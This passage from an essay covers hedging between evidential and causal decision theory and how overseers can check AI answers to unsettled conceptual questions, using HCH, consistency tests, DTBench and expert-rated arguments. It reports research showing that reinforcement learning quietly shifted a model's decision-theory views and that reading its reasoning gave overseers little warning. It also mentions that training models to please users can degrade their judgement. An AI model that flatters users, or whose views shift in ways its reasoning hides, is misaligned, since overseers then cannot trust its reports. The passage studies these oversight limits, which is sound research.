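- Both boxes, on EDT: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1
- Both boxes instead of one, on CDT: exactly 1 more, whatever the closed box holds

So 8.8 lives are at stake if EDT is right and one life if CDT is. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, she should take one box if her confidence in EDT exceeds about 10 percent. In the ordinary money version, where the stakes are $979,000 and $1,000, the threshold is about one in a thousand.

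MacAskill and colleagues offer several reasons for hedging in this way. Suppose the visible box holds $980,000 and the closed one may hold $1,000,000. On EDT the two choices are then worth the same, $990,000, while on CDT taking both boxes is $980,000 better. If the visible box is empty, the two choices are worth the same on CDT, while on EDT taking only the closed box is $980,000 better. Someone unsure which theory is right therefore loses nothing on either theory by taking both boxes in the first case and only the closed one in the second. Each theory permits this pair of choices, but neither explains why she *should* make it.

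Intuitions also vary with the stakes. Suppose a virtually infallible predictor puts a million doses in the closed box if it forecasts one-boxing, and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Most people would feel that the chooser should leave the gum. Now suppose the visible box holds a million doses instead, and the predictor adds the gum to the doses in the closed box if it forecasts one-boxing. Taking both boxes now seems right, though EDT still favours one box by a stick of gum. In one study, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake on EDT than on CDT. If intuitions shift like this, the verdicts in a reflective equilibrium may partly be hedges between theories, and so poor evidence for any one of them.

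Their last argument involves a book sent back from the year 10,000, in which our descendants, after long reflection, set out the correct decision theory in terms that convince everybody. It costs $5. Whichever theory is true, she would do better to follow it without paying, so if she ought simply to do what the true theory recommends, she shouldn't buy the book. With lives at stake, that seems reckless. (Part of the appeal comes from knowing that the book is right, which a reader would ordinarily have to judge.)

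### Why the mixture leans towards EDT

The universe probably contains, or will contain, many people who reason much as she does and face similar choices. On EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, and that more people elsewhere will live. If she is altruistic, their results matter to her as much as her own. These correlated choosers therefore usually raise the stakes on EDT, but they never change the stakes on CDT, because she doesn't affect what they do.

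Suppose she is 99 percent confident in CDT and 1 percent confident in EDT. Taking one box is the better hedge if more than 99 lives are at stake on EDT, which is 11.25 times the original 8.8. If her choice makes each similar person only one percentage point more likely to do the same, each adds 0.088 of a life, and 1,025 such people are enough to reach 99. "The Evidentialist's Wager" compares this number with Bostrom's estimate that the earth could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length.

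There might also be people who tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the people similar to her, with her counted among the similar ones, EDT would be indifferent and CDT would decide. If they outnumbered the similar ones by enough, she should take both boxes even if she were nearly certain of EDT. The authors think that exact balance would be a strange coincidence, and that she should expect to be typical unless she has a reason to think otherwise. That is reasonable, but it means the whole argument depends on a guess about other people.

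The argument still applies if one rejects EDT outright because of XOR Blackmail. MacAskill and colleagues point out that FDT is also sensitive to correlated choosers, so confidence in FDT supports the same conclusion.

### Who sets the exchange rate?

Saying that more is at stake on EDT than on CDT requires a common scale. The same need arises in ethics. If someone is torn between a theory on which she should kill one person to save five and a theory on which she must not, she can't use either theory to work out how serious its wrongs are compared with the other's.

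MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier to compare value across decision theories than across moral theories. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are, so a life saved should have the same value on both. When a person's values come from her preferences rather than a moral theory, they use Joyce's general representation theorem to argue that the two theories can still share one scale.

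One could object that this scale is biased towards EDT. Compare total utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which maximises the average. If we set the two theories equal in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people a small benefit to everyone counts a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. The total view then wins whenever we hedge between them, which is a reason to distrust the scale. The paper gives an example in which its own scale favours CDT. A woman is choosing between boxes of $10,000 and $20,000 for charity, and her evil twin makes the same choice with half the money for an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The stakes are $10,000 on CDT and $4,800 on EDT. The scale would favour CDT even without the twin, since the stakes on EDT would then be $9,600, but including him shows that correlation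 can lower the stakes.

The reply answers the charge that EDT must win, but it doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to accept the exchange rate. She can share a value for outcomes and still deny that a life she has *evidence* of saving should count as much in the mixture as a life she *causes* to survive. This matters less than it sounds, because if she counted a life on CDT as worth a thousand on EDT, she would need about 1.1 million correlated people instead of 1,025. The authors argue that in an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of her, any finite exchange rate and any confidence in EDT above zero lead to the same choice. Their argument requires comparing infinite totals by looking at ever larger regions around her, a method they admit conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

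Some readers will see that robustness as a reason to distrust the rule. If the universe is big enough, even the smallest doubt about CDT is always enough to override CDT under this rule, so the arguments about which theory is true have almost no role.

The regress arises here too, because weighting theories by confidence and stakes is itself a theory of how to decide, and someone unsure about EDT and CDT should presumably be unsure about that as well. She might give some credence to a rule that never hedges and simply follows the theory she is most confident in. Then she needs another rule for weighing these rules. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They also leave open what kind of "ought" applies to her, since the true theory and the hedge are both supposed to determine what is rational for her. They conclude only that if she ought to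 hedge, and she is altruistic, she should usually act as EDT recommends.

If all this works, it tells her how to act, and she can take one box while still believing that CDT is probably true. An anti-realist can't reason this way, because she thinks there is no true theory to be unsure about. Nozick's 1993 proposal is closer to the anti-realist's position. He suggested that both kinds of expected value carry real weight in a decision, and that the weights measure their force, not anyone's confidence in them. The anti-realist would still have to choose the weights, and causal and evidential theorists would choose different ones.

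## What can an overseer check when a deliberation process returns an answer?

Someone unsure which theory is right can hedge between them when choosing, but an overseer is a person or system that must judge whether someone else's answer is right. Unlike a teacher marking sums, an overseer who asks an AI system whether to take one box has no answer key. Opening the boxes won't provide one, because both sides already agree about who ends up with how much.

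Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method of settling it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty both fit this definition, and researchers want AI systems to help with many questions of this kind.

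### A person who can consult copies of herself

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, proposed an idealised deliberator called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a woman has a machine that answers each of her questions exactly as she would if she had the same kind of machine to consult. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

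If someone asks her about Newcomb's problem, she might send out separate questions about what each theory recommends, whether Lewis's proof is valid, and how a two-boxer would best answer the riches argument. The copy who gets the question about Lewis's proof might send each case of the proof to a different copy. If everyone asks five questions and the process stops after ten levels, more than 12 million copies contribute to the answer, but she only has to combine five reports.

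Christiano wanted a precise model of a vague standard, a person's enlightened judgement, meaning the judgement she would reach if she could think a question through as carefully as she liked. He considered HCH the best precise model he had, though a problematic one. Nobody could run HCH in full, but an engineer could try to approximate it by training a system to imitate the person's answers.

The copies give the woman more time to think and let her divide the work, but they share her habits of thought. If she finds it obvious that she should treat the contents of the closed box as settled, every copy will too.

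### What the overseer can check without taking sides

If HCH or an AI system answers "take one box" and shows its reasoning, the overseer can check much of that reasoning regardless of her own view of Newcomb's problem.

An overseer can check whether the process is right about what each theory recommends, since causal and evidential theorists would agree on whether a calculation of either theory's expected values is correct. She can also check whether a proof is valid, but a halfer can accept the proof of Conitzer's theorem about additive games and still deny that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3.

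An overseer can also check whether the reasoning states the rival argument fairly by asking someone who holds the rival view whether she recognises it as her own. A causal theorist, for example, won't recognise a version in which two-boxers doubt that the predictor is accurate.

If the answer is "1/3", the overseer can check whether it is consistent with the process's other answers. For example, the answers are inconsistent if the process gives heads a probability of 1/3, endorses EDT and would pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, when the tickets bought at every awakening count. A thirder who follows EDT would pay at most 20 cents.

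The overseer can also reword the question. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models, which holds evidence from 20 subject areas fixed while varying the wording of the decision and the value of the outcomes. A model should recover the same decision problem from different wordings and ignore details that don't affect the choice. If an answer about Newcomb's problem changes when the boxes become envelopes, something other than the stated reasoning is producing it.

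Not every rewording is harmless, though. One can sort the possibilities in Newcomb's problem by whether the box is full or by whether the predictor was right, and a process that changes its answer between these descriptions may be responding to the dispute itself. A process that never changes its answer may simply be committed to one theory, since convinced causal and evidential theorists both pass every rewording test.

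Tests of logical consistency have the same limit. In one test from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability of a claim *A*, and ask another copy of the model for the probability of *A* and *B* together, which should never be higher. They say that inconsistency on a set of questions is a good sign that one can't, by default, trust the model's reasoning about them. But a halfer and a thirder can both be consistent. The thirder gives 1/3 to heads and 1/3 to "heads, and today is Monday", and the halfer gives 1/2 to each.

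These checks could expose a bad argument for taking one box. If the argument passes, the overseer still has to decide whether to accept its premises, at least one of which causal theorists will reject.

### Does deliberation define the right answer or estimate it?

We could define "the right choice" as the choice HCH would return. The overseer would then only need to check whether the system reproduces HCH. She couldn't run HCH, but she could test a single step by giving a real person a question and the answers to its sub-questions, then comparing the person's reply with the system's.

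If the right answer is defined as whatever HCH returns, an overseer could never find that HCH had made a mistake. Suppose a copy was asked about Newcomb's problem but sent up an idea for treating cancer instead, because she thought it more important. If HCH returned that idea, it would by this definition be the right answer to Newcomb's problem.

If HCH's output is only an estimate of the right answer, it can be wrong, so the overseer needs some reason from outside HCH to think it is usually right.

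The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the first view as an account of values. On what he calls idealising subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. That version might know all the facts or have resolved the conflicts among her desires. This had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess about value, but he found it hard to say which idealisation should count.

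One of his examples is a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her has to decide whether her idealised self would have read it. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. If her idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for her, no independent fact about value settles which description is correct.

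Carlsmith considers choosing the deliberation procedure according to a person's present preferences. But those preferences may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that they were mistaken. Choosing the procedure her idealised self would pick is circular, like insisting that a vote on the best voting system be counted using the best voting system. It also doesn't help much if people who go through a procedure then endorse it, since brainwashed people may approve of the brainwashing.

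He also found no natural place to stop the deliberation. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years settle what is valuable, it is hard to say why a hundred copies thinking for longer shouldn't overrule them. Christiano defined HCH with no last level, but any version that somebody could build must have one.

The same difficulties arise if we use idealisation to define the right choice in Newcomb's problem. A woman might become a one-boxer if she read Ahmed first and a two-boxer if she read Gibbard and Harper first, so the right choice for her would depend on her reading order. She would reject taking only the $1,000 whatever the order, since no theory recommends it, but her choice between one-boxing and two-boxing might vary.

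Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her possible idealised selves as advisers, but has to decide for herself how far to trust them. He also doubts that there are special facts about which decision theory is right, in addition to the ordinary facts about the world. In his 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. He hopes they will do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, even if other ways of reflecting would have led to different conclusions.

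In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Wei Dai (2010) starts from a different intuition, that people have made real progress in decision theory. They once had no concept of probability, then learned to calculate expected values, update their beliefs on evidence and maximise expected utility, and more recently came to suspect that this approach is wrong or incomplete. If it is wrong, he thinks, it is wrong for more than just humans. Someone could build a highly intelligent machine that followed the approach and could never notice the flaw, and Dai would call that machine defective rather than conclude that the flaw was a matter of opinion. But he then asks whether this intuition is correct and how we can tell.

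Dai doesn't extend the intuition to ethics, where he thinks objective truth is either absent or much harder to find. So someone could accept both Carlsmith's view of values and Dai's view of decision theory. They would treat HCH's answers as advice on what to care about, but as evidence about whether to take one box.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether humans can recognise truths of this kind. Dai finds it surprising that they can, because philosophical ability would have done little to help our ancestors survive. He suggests that the ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, a side effect of selection for something else, or a piece of luck. If it is nearly universal, agreement between people and very different machines would be good evidence. If it is a side effect of human evolution, a machine could excel at everything else and still lack it.

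### Agreement with the overseer

The overseer's simplest check is to compare the answer with her own. If she is the person on whom HCH is based, she should expect it to agree with her whether or not she is right, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Agreement from an AI system may be weak evidence too. Cooper and colleagues (2025) warn that training a model aggressively to please its users can make its judgement worse.

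Disagreement can be more useful to the overseer if it comes with an argument she hasn't considered. But a bad argument can still persuade her. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as when a fiery speaker could convince an audience of anything. The overseer could test for this by asking the system for its best case for taking one box and, on another day, its best case for taking both. If she believes whichever case she read last, her conviction isn't evidence for either.

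If only one of the arguments convinces her, she has learned which premises she accepts, and another overseer might find that she accepts the opposing ones. Carlsmith adds that the idea doesn't catch every bad influence, since some messages might mislead people because of what they contain. And a person would have grown attached to a different hometown if she had been born there, but few people think this discredits her attachment.

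### A record on questions with known answers

If some questions similar to the disputed ones had known answers, an overseer could judge the process by whether it got those right, as we judge a surveyor by past measurements.

Oesterheld and other researchers have written such questions for language models. They first described their dataset in 2024, and its current version is DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark. The questions concern situations in which someone predicts a model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, the dataset has 537 multiple-choice questions of two kinds:

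- 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers
- 130 attitude questions, which don't, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem

Someone who knows the definitions can work out, for instance, that CDT recommends betraying one's copy in a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not she thinks that is good advice. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, checked all the answers. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right, missing about eight. They think the highest possible score is at or very near 100 percent.

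The best models can now reliably work out what a theory implies in cases involving a predictor or a copy, so they are useful for the neutral checks. The attitude questions don't count towards the score, because scoring them would measure agreement with the designers. Epoch AI does record how many of a model's attitude answers match EDT, but only as a description of the model.

An overseer might also look at success in mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to verify, but there is some evidence that this skill doesn't carry over automatically to conceptual questions. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested how well models judged critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments, with and without lengthy reasoning before answering. Companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. The reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the difference was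 usually small. With reasoning, for example, Claude Opus 4's error score fell from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that training on easily verified answers doesn't generalise to conceptual questions, though newer models may differ.

The history of philosophy might provide a closer test. A commenter on Dai's post observes that once a philosophical question gets a definite answer, people start calling it mathematics or science. Another points out that much of philosophical logic became mathematical logic, and that decision theory has moved partly into economics and AI. An overseer could give a process only what people knew before one of these questions was settled, then check whether the process reached the answer people later accepted. If the process were an AI system, she would have to keep the later work out of its training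 data.

Passing this test would be a better reason to trust a deliberation process than a high score in mathematics. But the test can only include questions that people have settled, and Newcomb's problem is still unsettled after half a century.

### When many deliberators agree

Agreement among independent deliberators can be strong evidence. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of being right about a question with two possible answers, and the overseer initially considers both answers equally likely. If ten of them agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1. If the ten are copies that always answer alike, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

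The calculation also depends on each deliberator being right 60 percent of the time. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, the same agreement would mean odds of 58 to 1 that they were wrong. The overseer has to assume this rate for Newcomb's problem because she has no answer key to measure it against.

An overseer who relies on agreement has to decide whose agreement to count. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. But these 200 answers come from only two systems, which probably learned from much of the same text. Most of the decision theorists surveyed in 2020 favoured taking both boxes, which FDT rejects, but they aren't independent either, since they read the same books and taught one another.

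*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* also shows how easily training can change a model's opinion. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both betrayed, each got nothing. If only one betrayed, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

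They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. For each version of the game, they collected 16 of the model's answers and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Answers that beat the group's average became more likely, and those below it became less likely. For different numbers of cooperators, the scores work out as follows:

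| Cooperators among the 16 | Score for cooperating | Score for betraying | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | None betray | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | None cooperate | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, betraying scores about 1.13 points more than cooperating, so the training always favours betrayal. But the average score falls as betrayal spreads, and when every copy betrays, each gets nothing instead of the 1 point it would have had if all had cooperated. The scoring method varies one answer while holding the others fixed, as a causal theorist would. Rewarding whole groups for their average scores would have favoured cooperation, as an evidential theorist would.

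After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The researchers had trained it on games, such as one in which two stallholders chose whether to cut their prices, and not on debates about decision theory.

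Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have given the overseer much warning. Before training, Kimi began the stallholder game by concluding that cutting the price was better whatever the other stall did. It then noticed that an identical model reading the same sheet would make the same choice, went back and forth several times, and kept its price up. Both arguments were mostly in good order, and an overseer could have judged each a fair statement of its theory without being able to predict which one Kimi would follow.

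The new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. Kimi answered yes when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin in 0 of 20 answers before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. It never answered yes, in 20 answers before training and 20 after, when asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, although most of the forum's users favour cooperating. An overseer who asked only the second question would have missed the change.

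The researchers stress that their setting was very simple and that companies are unlikely to train models on exactly these games. They expect more ordinary training with several AI systems to create weaker and noisier pressure, though there may be much more of it, and they think companies might easily reverse the effect. Still, the result gives the overseer a reason to ask how the developers scored a model before she treats its opinion about decision theory as a result of deliberation.

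### Judging arguments instead of answers

Cooper and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the need for known correct answers by grading arguments. They argue that it is easier to judge whether an argument is good than whether its conclusion is true, especially when existing arguments are available for comparison. They note that few of the big disputes in philosophy have ended, but both sides often agree about which arguments matter.

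Their dataset pairs positions with critiques, and experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness, clarity and how central its target is to the position. In one pair, the position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique at or near 0 overall, because reporting a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The objection in another critique is that the second premise hides the moral claim, since calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones. The experts rated it 0.95 or higher.

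Nobody needs a theory of morality to see the difference between these critiques. To find out how far such agreement extends, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. After they discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, their final ratings were no more than 0.3 apart in most cases where they had strongly disagreed. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, one of them about how compelling a thought experiment was.

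This is encouraging for an overseer, but it comes from a small group who chose to work together, and Cooper and colleagues grant that other raters might have produced different results. They also point out an exception. If a position depends entirely on the claim that one ought to take one box, and a critique denies that claim, anyone rating the critique has to take a side on Newcomb's problem.

The method should work for some arguments about the boxes but not others. Causal and evidential theorists can both judge the objection that one of Lewis's probabilities is undefined if the woman is certain what she will do. They are unlikely to agree on the strength of the objection that one-boxers simply had more money in front of them. There is also no agreed way to turn ratings into a verdict. Horgan built matching arguments for one box and for two, and a panel could rate both highly.

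AI systems have been improving at this kind of judging. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. A model's score on this test is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. The experts' own ratings vary, so a perfect judge would score only about 85. The Conceptual Reasoning Index weights this test at 60 percent and the consistency test and DTBench's capability questions at 20 percent each, so its ceiling is about 91. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Some of the people behind the index work at Anthropic. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the group loosely estimated that the argument test would start to become less useful in about a year.

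A model that reached the ceiling would rate arguments much as these experts do. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 herself, so the standard is mostly one careful person's judgement, with others checking a sample. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the group's November 2025 announcement of an earlier version, says that only a small minority of the items then concerned AI safety or decision theory. The group promised more of these, but a model could still score well on the whole dataset while judging arguments about problems like Newcomb's poorly.

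Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a more optimistic view of where this leads. It argues that AI systems might do philosophy quickly because it needs no laboratory, that superintelligent systems might devise clever ways of making AI better at it, and that developers can presumably copy whatever lets humans know things about philosophy. The last reason would give the overseer a machine as good at philosophy as a thoughtful person, but thoughtful people disagree about Newcomb's problem. Forethought expects that upgraded versions of today's models could make competent philosophical decisions without answering every philosophical question.

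### Acting without an answer key

An overseer who can't check which recommendation is right can ask the process to report what each theory recommends, and how much worse the other choice is according to that theory, instead of just "take one box". For Sleeping Beauty, the process could report which degree of belief is best under each way of adding up her errors. The overseer can check every part of such a report.

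*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* suggests how to build a system that does this. It describes models trained to notice when a decision problem leaves out something needed to solve it, such as the cost of a mistake. The models learned to name what was missing, but got worse at solving complete problems. The researchers therefore combined two specialists. The first names the missing item, or passes a complete problem to the second, which decides. An overseer could treat the decision theory as a missing item in Newcomb's problem. Many causal and evidential theorists would object that nothing is missing, because the true theory isn't an extra input that the customer supplies. They could still agree that the system's report is accurate.

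Conditional answers don't settle what to do, so the overseer might also ask the process how confident it is in each theory. She can check that the probabilities add up to 1 and that its advice follows from them. With a weather forecaster, she could also check whether it rains on 70 percent of the days he gives a 70 percent chance of rain. She can't do that with "70 percent confident in CDT", because the truth about CDT is never revealed. She would also need a way to compare what is at stake on each theory, and how to do that is disputed.

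The overseer can instead postpone any decision she couldn't reverse. MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses risks building in errors we can't yet see. The same caution applies to permanently building one decision theory into AI systems that many people will rely on. Someone who takes the wrong number of boxes in Newcomb's problem loses money once, but AI systems with the wrong theory permanently built in would repeat the mistake in every decision where the choice of theory matters.

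If a predictor will scan an AI system tomorrow, a developer who leaves its decision theory open today may lose the million, so waiting isn't neutral. All three theories favour committing to one box before the forecast, so an overseer could approve that commitment without knowing which theory is right. She could leave open what the system should do about forecasts already made, because causal theorists disagree with the others about those.
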